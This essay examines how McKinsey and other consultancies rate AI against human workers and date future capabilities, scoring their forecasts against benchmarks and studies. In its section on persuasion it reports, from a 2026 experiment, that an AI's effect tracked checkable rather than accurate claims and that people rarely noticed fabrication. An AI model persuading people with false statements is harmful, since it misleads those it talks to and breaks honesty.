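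The high score on GDPval doesn't extend to all desk work either. GDPval's tasks come with exactly the information they require. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, gives AI systems tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take experts about two hours, and hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. The best score in February 2026 was 30 percent. The low score can't be attributed to the irrelevant files alone, because Mercor's experts also refined the tasks to make them hard for AI, and a model marks the answers against a list of required facts. Some GDPval tasks have become easier with time. About 5 percent ask for something like a forecast of the energy market in early 2025, which a system with web access can now look up.

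Neither score is a percentile, although GDPval's can come close to one. Two equally good professionals would beat each other equally often, so parity is 50 percent if each tie counts as half a win. Counted this way, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 67 percent (60 percent wins plus half of the 14 percent ties), so its work ranked, on average, at about the 67th percentile of the professionals in the comparison. A system that worked at the 90th percentile on three-quarters of the tasks and produced nothing usable on the rest would get about the same average, but an employer would treat it very differently from one that worked near the 67th percentile on every task.

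By the same reasoning, the latest Remote Labor Index score of 41 percent is more impressive than it looks. A second freelancer of equal skill would match or beat the first at least half the time, but not always, so 41 percent is not far from parity. The freelancers are also a demanding comparison group, since each had at least 2,000 hours of paid work on the platform.

A stricter standard gives a lower rating, because marks for partly finished work can add up to a respectable score before any of the work is good enough to use. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on regular staff work at the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026 the best two models earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six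 models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Right once and right every time

A score from a single try doesn't show how consistently a system answers the same question correctly on repeated tries. Suppose a model answers 95 percent of easy questions correctly on one try. If its errors on each try fall at random across the questions, it will get only about 86 percent of them right three times in a row (0.95³).

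If the model always failed the same 5 percent of questions instead, its score over three tries would still be 95 percent. When a system always misreads a certain type of chart, an employer can give those charts to a person, but it is harder to plan for a system that misreads a different chart each day.

People are inconsistent too, so an assessor needs a human baseline on the same repeated questions to convert the model's 86 percent into a human performance level. The model would be at the median if the median worker also scored 86 percent, but well below it if the median worker scored 99 percent.

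### What McKinsey still considers out of reach

In November 2025, Yee and colleagues wrote that to match people entirely, machines would have to adapt across contexts, show advanced fine motor skills, coordinate reliably at scale, exercise social and moral judgement, and take responsibility for outcomes, all at acceptable cost and risk.

For software agents, the main gap is in interpreting intention and emotion, as when a teacher notices from a pupil's face that an explanation has failed or a salesperson senses that a client is losing interest. About a third of nonphysical working hours in the United States involve such skills, most of which Yee and colleagues consider beyond AI's reach. For robots, the gap is in fine motor control, such as grasping delicate objects or handling surgical instruments.

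These judgements agree with the OECD's low ratings for social interaction and manipulation. They also suggest little change since 2017 in the social and emotional group, which McKinsey placed below the median that year. But some items on the list aren't capabilities. Nobody can rank a machine against the median worker at taking responsibility, because that depends on law and on whom the customer can sue. That item and the condition about cost belong in the later step of estimating when employers will use the technology.

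A capability forecast should include dexterity, and its rating needs regular checks. Hinchcliffe reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a test in which a general language model controls two simulated robot arms, while GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 percent. Simulated objects are simpler than real ones, and the result doesn't show that a robot could pick ripe raspberries. But it means a dexterity rating from 2025 may already be too low for tasks that depend more on deciding how to move than on sensitive fingers.

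### Logical reasoning on three instruments

Yee and colleagues class reasoning among the tasks better suited to automation, but that classification doesn't give a performance level. Three instruments do rate logical reasoning, and their ratings together cover every level of McKinsey's scale.

AI was at level 2 on the OECD's problem-solving scale. It could solve professional problems once someone had stated them in technical terms, but it was unreliable with problems stated in everyday language. Most adults can handle everyday problems stated that way, so "below median" is a reasonable rating.

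GDPval suggests a higher level. AI won or tied in 74 percent of comparisons, which puts it above the median professional on self-contained desk tasks. The test doesn't isolate reasoning, however, because an ugly spreadsheet or good prose can also affect which work wins.

Current systems rate highest in competition mathematics. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that in 2025 leading systems reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Hardly any workers could do this, so this performance is far into the top quartile of any ordinary reference population. The same report calls AI's performance "jagged" because systems still fail at some tasks that seem simple.

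| Instrument | Date of result | Result | Rough level on McKinsey's scale | Next date to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD problem-solving scale | November 2024 | Level 2 of 5 | Below median | Median |
| GDPval | February 2026 | 74% wins and ties | Median, among professionals | Top quartile |
| Mathematical Olympiad problems | 2025 | Gold-medal standard | Top quartile | None |

The ratings differ partly because the OECD's experts rated weaker systems than those of 2025. Progress can't explain the whole spread, because the Olympiad result is older than the GDPval result and gives a higher level. The instruments also use different definitions of reasoning. An Olympiad problem states everything the solver needs to know. The OECD's level 4 requires a system to notice, in a complex social setting, that there is a problem to solve, so a system that could prove any theorem put to it could still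 be below that level.

### Choosing an instrument

The best instrument is the one whose tasks, conditions and comparison group most closely match the forecast's definition. A consultancy that wants to know when AI will write market reports as well as its analysts can start from GDPval, after checking that its analysts also receive clean files and complete instructions. If they usually have to search a messy shared drive, APEX-Agents is a closer match. An animation studio should look at the Remote Labor Index, preferably the results for video alone, because the overall rate includes logos, music and floor plans.

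For unsupervised work, a consistency score matters more than a single-try score. A system that reads each of ten fields on a form correctly 97 percent of the time gets the whole form right about 74 percent of the time if its errors are independent (0.97^10). If a clerk checks every form, the 97 percent figure is more relevant.

Where no good test exists, as in much of social interaction and fine manipulation, the OECD's descriptions of each level are a better starting point than a promising video. The OECD's ratings date from 2024, so the forecaster should check whether current systems now meet the description of the next level up. For manipulation, typical level 3 tasks include setting a table for a meal, which a robotics team can try many times in unfamiliar kitchens.

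When two suitable instruments disagree, it is better to run the forecast from both results than to average them, because averaging hides the disagreement. For example, a published test might put a system 0.3 standard deviations above the median claims handler, while an insurer's own trial on 200 letters puts it 0.2 below. If the system improves by 0.25 standard deviations a year, it will reach the profession's top quartile in about one and a half years from the higher starting level and three and a half years from the lower one. If the insurer finds that the trial letters were handwritten and the published ones typed, it can use the starting level from whichever test better matches the letters it receives.

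## How consultancies estimate the years to the next level

In 2017 McKinsey's analysts had a starting level for each capability and needed a range of years for the next one. They couldn't simply extend a line on a graph, because nobody had tracked how machines rank among workers from year to year. The technical appendix to the 2017 study describes a mixture of expert opinion and indirect evidence instead. In outline, the analysts:

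1. interviewed and surveyed experts from industry and universities;
2. extrapolated measures of technical performance;
3. looked at recent commercial successes;
4. looked at research publications and patents;
5. compared the computing power a capability would need with the growth that Moore's law predicts;
6. adjusted the dates for constraints that could hold the technology back.

Only the experts can directly estimate when a machine will match a given share of workers. The other inputs measure related things, and someone has to convert those measurements into years.

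### Expert opinion

Experts know things that aren't in the published figures. A robotics professor may know that a mechanical hand breaks after a few hundred grasps, despite looking impressive on video, or that three laboratories have quietly given up on the same approach. For capabilities with few good tests, such as social reasoning, expert opinion is almost the only evidence.

Answering the question also requires knowledge that a technical expert may lack. A specialist in language software may not know how well the median worker reads a tenancy agreement. If one expert pictures that worker as a lawyer and another as a warehouse worker, they will give different years even if they agree about the technology.

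Experts may also disagree about what counts as reaching a level. Suppose two experts both expect a first laboratory success in 2028 and a dependable product in 2034. If one answers 2028 and the other 2034, the chart will show a six-year range even though they expect the same thing. Careful question wording prevents much of this, and surveys of AI researchers have tested how much wording matters.

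### Trends in performance

Extrapolation works best where a capability has a good measure with a long history. Suppose a speech recogniser made 16 errors per 100 words four years ago and makes 8 now, while the median typist makes 5 and a top-quartile typist makes 3. The forecaster has to choose a curve to estimate when the recogniser will reach each level.

| Assumption | Years to the median typist | Years to the top-quartile typist |
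|---|---|---|
| Errors fall by 2 per 100 words each year | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Errors halve every four years | 2.7 | 5.7 |

Both curves fit the two data points perfectly, but their forecasts differ by about a year for the median and by more than three years for the top quartile. The gap widens for more distant targets.

The measure also has to represent the capability. A speech recognizer's error rate on clear recordings of people reading aloud is a poor guide to how well it will understand an order shouted in a restaurant kitchen. For creativity, forecasters had no measure to extrapolate that most experts would have accepted.

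### Products, papers and patents

A product that customers keep buying is better evidence of current capability than a demonstration, because it works outside the laboratory at a price someone will pay. Forecasters can use it to correct a starting level that is too low, but it is much less useful for estimating how long the next level will take. For example, robots that carry shelves across flat warehouse floors are a commercial success in mobility, but their sales figures don't help estimate when a robot will be able to climb stairs with a parcel.

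Commercial success doesn't require human-level performance either. A robot vacuum cleaner misses corners that a person would reach, but people buy it because it saves them work. Failures are also easy to overlook. If ten companies try to sell a laundry-folding machine and one survives, a list of recent successes will include only that one.

Counts of publications and patents show where researchers and companies are putting their effort, sometimes years before a product appears. These counts are hard to convert into dates because a field can publish heavily both when it is advancing quickly and when it is stuck. Patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, and companies keep some of their best methods secret while patenting some ideas that never work well. The counts might help an analyst choose between two equally plausible dates, but they are too weak to produce a date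 by themselves.

### Computing power and Moore's law

Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters often use it as a rough guide to how quickly computing gets cheaper. If a capability needs 1,000 times more computing than a developer can afford in 2017, the amount the developer can afford has to double about ten times (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At two years per doubling, that takes about 20 years, so the capability becomes affordable around 2037.

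The result depends heavily on guesses that are hard to check. Doubling every 18 months would bring the date forward to 2032. If the capability needs 10,000 times more computing instead of 1,000, the date would be almost seven years later. In 2017 nobody knew how much computing it would take to follow a conversation as well as the median worker, and a tenfold error would not have been surprising.

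This calculation also leaves out growth in spending. A developer who spends 100 times as much on computing gets the equivalent of 6.6 doublings at once, which would otherwise take 13 years. Better algorithms save further time. A date based on Moore's law alone will therefore be too late whenever budgets grow quickly, as they did for language models after 2017. It can also be too early for capabilities held back by something other than computing, such as a robot hand's lack of touch sensing.

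### Constraints and the final range

In the last step, the analysts can move a date when they see an obstacle not reflected in the other inputs, such as a shortage of recorded hand movements for training robots. This is reasonable, but it means their judgement can override the results of all the earlier steps.

A forecast of adoption can count the same delay twice if experts include barriers to adoption in their capability dates. McKinsey's study of labour markets in Europe and the United States, *A new future of work* (Hazan, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2024), lists integration with existing systems, cost relative to wages, regulation and consumer acceptance among the factors that slow adoption. McKinsey's model adds these delays after the capability date. An expert who thinks "hospitals will never allow it before 2040" and gives 2040 as the capability date has already included some of them.

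How analysts combine the inputs can matter as much as the inputs themselves. Suppose that for fine motor skill the experts' answers run from 2030 to 2050, the performance trend gives 2029 and the computing calculation gives 2036. An analyst who reports the earliest and latest figures gets a range of 2029 to 2050. Another takes the middle of the experts' range, 2040, gives it half the weight and each calculation a quarter, and gets 2036, perhaps with a few years either side. Both followed the same list of steps, but a company planning a factory for 2033 would draw different conclusions from their charts.

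### The 2023 survey

For *The economic potential of generative AI*, McKinsey kept the framework and surveyed experts in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request. The survey covered cognitive, language, and social and emotional capabilities, but not sensory perception or the four physical capabilities.

The people McKinsey asked were well placed to judge what the next few language models would do, but less obviously qualified to judge how well the median worker senses that a colleague is upset. People who choose to work on a technology may expect more from it than outsiders do. The report also appeared soon after the release of ChatGPT, when enthusiasm was high, which could have pulled the answers towards earlier years. None of this proves the answers were too early, and specialists who had watched the technology closely may have been the first to see how fast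 it was moving.

The limited scope can distort comparisons between capabilities. A nurse who explains a procedure and then inserts a drip uses both language and dexterity. If a forecaster takes the language date from the 2023 survey and the dexterity date from 2017, part of the gap between the two dates comes from six years of news about AI rather than a difference in difficulty.

The resulting chart shows 11 of the 18 capabilities. Five of the missing seven were already in the top quartile in 2017, so they had no next level to reach. The other two are fine motor skills and mobility, which matter a great deal for physical work.

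### Later editions

Hazan and colleagues say they assess the current and future availability of technology for all 18 capabilities. Their technical appendix describes no new survey of capability experts and refers readers to two 2023 McKinsey reports for the full method. Their 2024 study is therefore best treated as a reuse of the 2023 dates, not as independent confirmation of them.

McKinsey's Skill Change Index, introduced by Yee and colleagues in 2025, estimates how much automation could affect each work skill over the following five years. Accounting and coding are among the skills with the greatest potential disruption, while negotiation and coaching are among those likely to change least. The index is useful for planning a training budget for 2030, but it doesn't estimate when AI will negotiate as well as the median salesperson. With a low score, that could happen in 2032 or in 2060.

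The European edition of *Agents, robots, and us*, by Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, appeared in May 2026 but reports automation potential for 2024. Its estimate of the share of work that "existing" technology could do comes from the experts' late scenario, so even this figure depends on their projected timeline. A new forecast that starts from it would first need updated ratings.

### The dates McKinsey has published

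McKinsey's charts show most dates as bars without printed years, so readers have to estimate the ends of each bar by eye. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?*, a collection of 15 charts with written descriptions, is a more reliable source. Its description of the capability chart gives approximate years for eight capabilities, as estimated in 2017 and in 2023.

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate |
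|---|---|---|
| Generating novel patterns and categories | about 2023 | about 2020 |
| Creativity | about 2048 | about 2023 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | about 2043 | about 2023 |
| Natural-language understanding | about 2055 | about 2025 |
| Social and emotional sensing | about 2037 | about 2030 |
| Social and emotional output | about 2048 | about 2031 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | about 2050 | about 2033 |
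| Coordinating with multiple agents | about 2045 | about 2035 |
| Natural-language generation | no change | no change |
| Articulating and displaying output | no change | no change |
| Sensory perception | no change | no change |

McKinsey labels these years "latest median estimates", which could mean the newest estimates for median human performance, the latest year in each range for reaching the median, or the median of the experts' answers. For language understanding, the earliest year for median performance in the 2017 estimates was 2027, so the 2055 in the table cannot be the early end of that range. It could be the middle, but then an evenly spaced range would run to 2083. It is more naturally read as the late end, which also fits the 2023 estimates, where the range would run from 2023 to 2025.

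If that interpretation is right, the table shows when McKinsey expected AI to reach the median on the slower path. For language understanding, 2025 would then mean "by about 2025 at the latest", a much stronger claim than "probably around 2025". The wording allows either interpretation, so anyone who quotes these years should say which one they are using.

"No change" is ambiguous too. The 2023 survey didn't cover sensory perception, so that capability's date probably stayed the same because nobody asked about it again. For language generation, which the survey did cover, "no change" may mean that the experts reviewed the old date and agreed with it.

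The collection also forecasts that AI will reach median human performance in most of the charted capabilities by the end of the 2020s, and that it will compete with the top 25 percent of people in "any and all" of them before 2040. A single late capability would make the second forecast false. If the 11 outcomes were independent, a forecaster would have to be 99 percent sure of each one to be 90 percent sure of all 11 (0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90). The outcomes are probably linked, since better language models help with several capabilities at once, so the required confidence in each is somewhat lower.

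The comparison group also seems to have changed. The 2017 appendix used the top quartile of the global labour pool, while the later collection refers to the top 25 percent of people "completing" the tasks, and to business-related tasks. If this means people who do such tasks for a living, the standard is much higher, but it may only be loose wording in a summary for general readers.

### What a range can mean

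A bar from 2027 to 2055 may or may not express a probability, depending on how the analysts drew it. They might have taken the lowest and highest answers from a group of experts, averaged the experts' own lower and upper limits, or worked out one scenario with fast progress and another with slow progress.

If the bar runs from the lowest answer to the highest, its length depends on how many people the analysts asked. Suppose experts' best guesses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of eight years. On average, the lowest and highest of five answers will be about 19 years apart. With 20 answers the gap is about 30 years, and with 50 it is about 36. The larger survey contains more information about the date, but its longer bar makes the date look more uncertain. A reader who doesn't know how many experts answered can't tell whether a long bar belongs to a well-studied capability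 or a badly studied one.

Hazan and colleagues explain the two ends of the range in McKinsey's model of work automation. The early scenario sets every parameter to the fastest value they consider plausible, and the late scenario sets every parameter to the slowest. They expect the actual outcome to fall between the two but give no probability for this.

Setting every assumption to an extreme at once usually produces a wide range, but how cautious that range is depends on whether the assumptions are independent. Suppose a forecast adds up three delays, and the forecaster is 80 percent sure of each to within five years either way. Adding the extremes gives 15 years either way. If the delays are independent and normally distributed, an 80 percent range for the total is only about nine years either way, because one long delay tends to offset a short one. The 15-year range would then contain the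 true date about 97 percent of the time. But if the same cause, such as a halt in investment, would lengthen all three delays together, the 15-year range would contain it only 80 percent of the time.

McKinsey's midpoint scenario is the arithmetic average of its early and late scenarios, so it isn't necessarily the most likely outcome. If the early date is 2027 and the late date is 2055, the midpoint is 2041. But if most experts had answered 2030 to 2035 and two pessimists had answered 2055, hardly anyone would consider 2041 the best guess.

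Scenario names can also mislead. Hazan and colleagues use the midpoint as their only scenario for the United States. For Europe they call it the "faster" scenario, although it is far from the fastest in the model. Their "slower" scenario for Europe averages the midpoint and the late scenario, because reaching the midpoint by 2030 would require workers to change occupations much more often than they did before the pandemic.

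### What an outsider needs in order to check a date

Hazan and colleagues also surveyed executives about the skills their companies would need. Their appendix describes that survey in some detail, which makes a good comparison with the information it gives about the capability estimates.

| Information | Survey of executives | Capability estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,128 | Not given |
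| Who they were | Top executives in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States, at companies with at least 50 employees | Not given |
| When and how | March 2024, in a ten-minute online survey | Reference to the 2023 reports |
| Make-up of the sample | Country, industry, company size and profitability | Not given |
| Check against other work | Similar results to a World Economic Forum report of 2023 | None described |

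The executives' answers about the skills a company will need in 2030 are also guesses, and aren't necessarily more accurate. But a reader can see, for example, that 305 of the respondents were American and judge whether the results apply to a Spanish retailer.

To judge a capability date, an outsider would most need to know how many experts McKinsey asked, how it chose them, exactly what it asked and what each expert answered. Twenty answers clustered around 2030 with two outliers at 2055 would support a very different plan from 22 answers spread evenly from 2030 to 2055. The outsider would also need to know the weights linking the answers to trends, patents and computing, and what probability, if any, the range represents.

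With this information, others could repeat the exercise and learn why a result changed. If a later survey moved the date for social reasoning from 2033 to 2029, they could check whether the same people had changed their minds or McKinsey had asked different people. Without it, they can't tell whether a new date reflects new evidence about the technology.

### McKinsey's defence

McKinsey presents its estimates as scenarios rather than point predictions. It accepts that they will be "precisely wrong" but hopes they will be "directionally right".

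It is reasonable for McKinsey to give a rough range, because no method available in 2017 could have dated median creativity to within a few years, and a company can still use the range to decide which technologies to watch. Keeping the same 18 capabilities since 2017 is also useful because it lets readers see how McKinsey's view has changed.

"Directionally right" is too easy a standard, however, because nearly everyone in 2017 expected machines to improve. A useful forecast has to get something more specific right, such as the order of the capabilities, which a school or an employer could act on without knowing the years. But the order changed too. Of the eight capabilities with dates in the table, language understanding came last in the 2017 estimates and fourth in the 2023 estimates.

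The caveat also tends not to reach readers. In its collection of charts, McKinsey writes that generative AI "will perform" at the median for most of the capabilities by the end of the decade, and it doesn't mention scenarios beside the claim. A manager who sees only that sentence could reasonably treat it as a prediction.

### What other consultancies time

Other consultancies publish similar-looking timings for different events. Gartner, a technology research and consulting firm, places new technologies on a curve it calls the Hype Cycle and estimates how many years each needs to reach the "plateau of productivity", where mainstream adoption takes off. It uses broad bands, such as two to five years or five to ten. Because the plateau describes adoption rather than performance, a technology can reach it while performing far below the median person, as the robot vacuum cleaner did, or outperform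 most people and still be years away because it is expensive or hard to install.

PwC divided automation into three overlapping waves in its 2018 study *Will robots really steal our jobs?* An "algorithm" wave, lasting to the early 2020s, would automate simple calculation and the analysis of structured data. An "augmentation" wave, to the late 2020s, would automate more clerical work and add robots in partly controlled places such as warehouses. An "autonomy" wave, to the mid-2030s, would extend to manual dexterity and problem solving in changing surroundings. PwC estimated that the share of jobs at high risk of automation would rise from about 3 percent in the first wave to about 30 percent by the end of the third.

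PwC's waves put structured data first and open-ended problem solving last, much like McKinsey's 2017 dates. The similarity is weak support for either forecast, because both firms were drawing on the same general view of AI at the time. PwC's percentages also estimate how many jobs technology could largely automate, so they don't show when a machine would reach median human performance in an ability such as dexterity.

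The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) projected in 2015 that robots would perform about 25 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from about 10 percent. This is a forecast of actual use, which depends on wages and robot prices as well as on ability. It could come true if manufacturers bought more robots of existing kinds, with no progress towards human dexterity.

The year 2030 could appear in all four kinds of forecast about automatic forklifts and mean something different in each. In a McKinsey chart, it might mean that a machine somewhere has driven and stacked as well as the median worker. In Gartner's terms, it would mean that many warehouses are starting to buy such machines, and in PwC's, that the driver's job has become largely automatable. In a forecast like BCG's, it would be the year in which robots move a stated share of the pallets. A warehouse manager deciding whether to order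 driver-operated forklifts needs a date like Gartner's or BCG's, and can use McKinsey's only after adding the years it takes to develop, sell and install the machines.

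## Checking McKinsey's dates against what happened

A range of years can be a poor forecast because the event falls outside it, or because it is so wide that it would have contained almost any outcome. The interval score, which statisticians use to compare such forecasts, penalises both faults. For a range from year l to year u, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (years by which the event misses the range)

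The first part is the width of the range. In the second, 1 − α is the coverage, the probability that the range contains the event. An 80 percent range has an α of 0.2, the value that *Mortality and life expectancy forecasting for a group of populations* (2016) describes as customary, so each year outside the range adds ten points, and lower scores are better. The multiplier rises with the coverage, as *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains, so a forecaster who claims more certainty receives a larger penalty for the same miss.

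The multiplier rewards honest ranges. If a forecaster starts an 80 percent range one year earlier, the extra year always adds one point for width, but it avoids a ten-point penalty if the event comes before the original start. The change is worth making only if the chance of such an early event is above 10 percent. The same holds at the upper end, so the best range leaves a 10 percent chance on each side, as an 80 percent range should. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) describes the result as a reward for the shortest range that contains the outcome as often as it should.

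### Scoring the date for language understanding

McKinsey's 2017 range for when machines would reach the human median in language understanding began in 2027. Assume that the range ended in 2045 (an invented figure), that it was an 80 percent range, and that machines reached the median in 2023. The range is 18 years wide, and machines reached the median four years before it began, so the score is 18 + 10 × 4 = 58.

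| Assumptions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 + 10 × 4 | 58 |
| The range has 50 percent coverage | 18 + 4 × 4 | 34 |
| The range has 90 percent coverage | 18 + 20 × 4 | 98 |
| The range ended in 2055 | 28 + 10 × 4 | 68 |
| Machines reached the median in 2025 | 18 + 10 × 2 | 38 |
| Machines reach the median in 2030 | 18 + 0 | 18 |

McKinsey attaches no probability to its ranges, so the scorer assumed 80 percent. Changing that assumption moves the score from 34 to 98. The outcome of 2023 comes from McKinsey's own revised estimate, not a measurement.

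A score is useful only when compared with another forecast's score. Someone who knew almost nothing in 2017 and wrote "between 2017 and 2060" would score 43 whichever of those years machines reached the median. That is better than McKinsey's 58 if they reached it in 2023, but worse than McKinsey's 38 if they reached it in 2025.

For most other capabilities, McKinsey has given only one year in words, probably the late end of the range. That year is still enough to calculate a minimum score. If the late end is 2043 and the event happens in 2026, the score is at least 17. A range that includes 2026 must be at least 17 years wide, and each year the range starts after 2026 removes one point for width but adds ten in penalties.

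### The 2023 revision

McKinsey moved its earliest date for median language understanding from 2027 to 2023, which cut the wait, counted from 2017, from ten years to six. The latest date seems to have moved much further, from about 2055 to about 2025, if the years in McKinsey's written description of the chart are the late ends of its ranges. Across the eight capabilities with years for both editions, the dates moved 3 to 30 years earlier, with an average of 16. The wait for median social and emotional reasoning fell from 33 years in 2017 to ten in 2023.

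McKinsey also moved its top-quartile dates earlier. Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in Deseret News in July 2023 that McKinsey now expected top-quartile performance 20 to 25 years earlier than before in creativity, language, and social and emotional reasoning and sensing. Orrell took this to mean that AI would outperform three-quarters of the workforce in these skills by the mid-2030s. McKinsey's own summary of the chart gives a larger figure, 40 years "in some cases". The two figures may refer to different capabilities or different ends of the bars.

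The revision mostly concerned knowledge work. McKinsey raised its estimate of automation potential by 39 percentage points for educators and workforce trainers, but by only 4 for builders and farm workers. Its estimate for managing people and developing talent rose from 16 percent in 2017 to 49 percent in 2023.

All this shows that McKinsey's experts changed their minds, which is weaker evidence than a measured outcome. They could have been too pessimistic in 2017, too optimistic in 2023, or both.

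### Narrower ranges and greater confidence

The early and late scenarios also moved closer together. McKinsey interprets this as greater confidence that technology will reach the higher levels by certain times.

Some narrowing is reasonable, because closer events are usually easier to date. In 2017 McKinsey put median-level language understanding between 10 and 38 years away, if 2055 was the late end. By 2023 it put it at most two years away, and experts could try the systems. The argument is much weaker for capabilities still many years off, such as social and emotional reasoning.

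The interval score, where lower is better, shows how accurate a narrow range has to be. Suppose that in 2023 one forecaster expects AI to reach median human performance in social and emotional reasoning between 2030 and 2036, and another expects it between 2026 and 2046. If both ranges contain the event, the narrow one scores 14 points better. It loses that advantage if the event falls 1.4 years outside it. McKinsey has stated the start of the 2017 range in words only for language understanding, and its experts had just moved that start by four years. If the event fell four years outside the narrow range, that range would score 46 and the wide one 20.

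McKinsey's 2023 experts were also specialists in generative AI, and people who work on the same technology may agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with how well they can predict when AI will reach human-level social skills. Such agreement narrows the range of their forecasts without making it more accurate.

McKinsey's range for when employers will have automated half of working time narrowed much less, from 35 years (2035–2070) to 30 (2030–2060). That smaller change better fits the size of the earlier error. The events of 2017 to 2023 gave experts good reason to expect human-level performance sooner, but much less reason to think anyone could now date it precisely.

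### Language generation and persuasion

Few studies since then have compared AI with people closely enough to test a McKinsey date. One of the best is about persuasion, which requires a system to understand what someone has written and write a good answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then had a typed conversation, usually about 14 minutes long, with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

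| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people representative of the British public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, the highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, below the AI's average effect of 13.9.

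Speed explains much of the lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. A forecaster who considers the speed advantage unfair can use that result instead. The rating hardly changes, because a system that persuades as well as coached championship debaters is far above the 75th percentile of the public.

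The AI was also better at raising money. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The effects on political attitudes had mostly faded after five to ten months, when the AI's effect was 1.9 points and the humans' was no longer detectable.

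Persuasive writing isn't necessarily good writing. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An AI that wins over an insurer's customers with false statements about their policies isn't a top-quartile writer. All the conversations were typed, so they don't show how the AI would do face to face.

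AI had therefore reached the top quartile in typed persuasion by the time of these conversations, between about November 2025 and April 2026. If Orrell's reading is right, that is well before the end of McKinsey's 2023 range and decades before the end of the 2017 one. The verdict on the 2017 date is "late", meaning that AI reached that level well before it.

The experiment also provides evidence about language understanding, because a system can't win over an opponent in six exchanges without following what the opponent writes. Of those who began opposed to a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. Machines therefore probably reached the median for typed conversation before 2027, so the 2017 range began too late. The result doesn't establish whether they reached it in 2023 or 2025.

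### Logical reasoning

McKinsey's date for median logical reasoning and problem solving moved from about 2043 to about 2023. The most striking evidence since then comes from mathematics. In July 2026, AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores by their AI systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to NDTV. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, covers the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most. It counted 32 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

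For problems already stated precisely, the 2017 date was clearly late. AI passed both the median worker and the 75th percentile at least 17 years before 2043. Even if the 2017 range began early enough to include the event, its score would be at least 17.

AI's results in mathematics can't show whether McKinsey's date was right for everyday problems that nobody has stated precisely. Such problems limited AI's rating on the OECD's scale in 2024, and without a test of them we can't tell whether AI now handles them as well as the median worker.

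### Creativity

The date for median creativity moved even further, from about 2048 to about 2023. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues compared several models with 100,000 people on a short word test. Each participant names ten nouns as different from one another as possible, and software measures how far apart their meanings are. For example, "cat" and "parliament" score higher than "cat" and "dog".

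GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored above the human average, but the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any of the models. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the average of the upper half is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, at about the 79th percentile. That places GPT-4 between the 50th and 79th percentiles, above the median but not necessarily in the top quartile.

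By this test, the 2017 date was too late and the 2023 date was about right. But the test measures only a narrow part of creativity. A program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary might also do well, though it could not write an advertising campaign. For creative work that a client would pay for, neither date can be checked until McKinsey or someone else specifies the work and the people to compare AI with.

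### Emotional understanding

McKinsey's dates for the three social and emotional capabilities to reach the median moved from between 2037 and 2050 to the early 2030s.

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) gave six language models five tests that psychologists use on people. A typical question describes a situation at work or at home and asks what someone probably feels or how best to respond. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

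This is good evidence that AI has passed the human median for emotional reasoning about written situations, and it came about eight years before McKinsey's revised date of about 2033. The human scores come from earlier studies, but the 25-point gap is too large to be explained by small differences in test conditions.

The persuasion experiments provide some evidence on emotional output. People rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that, in a related set of ratings, people who feel convinced may simply rate everything about their partner more highly. It is harder to explain another result this way. Most human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. The AI led by 6.0 points in those conversations, so a warmer human approach did not close the gap.

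For typed exchanges, McKinsey's dates for reasoning, and probably for output, were too late in both editions. Neither study measures sensing. A nurse can tell that a patient is frightened from the patient's face, voice and posture, but a written test supplies that information in words. The 2023 edition's date for sensing is 2030, which hasn't arrived yet.

### Fine motor skill and mobility

For fine motor skill and mobility there is no precise McKinsey date to score, but recent results give some idea of the level.

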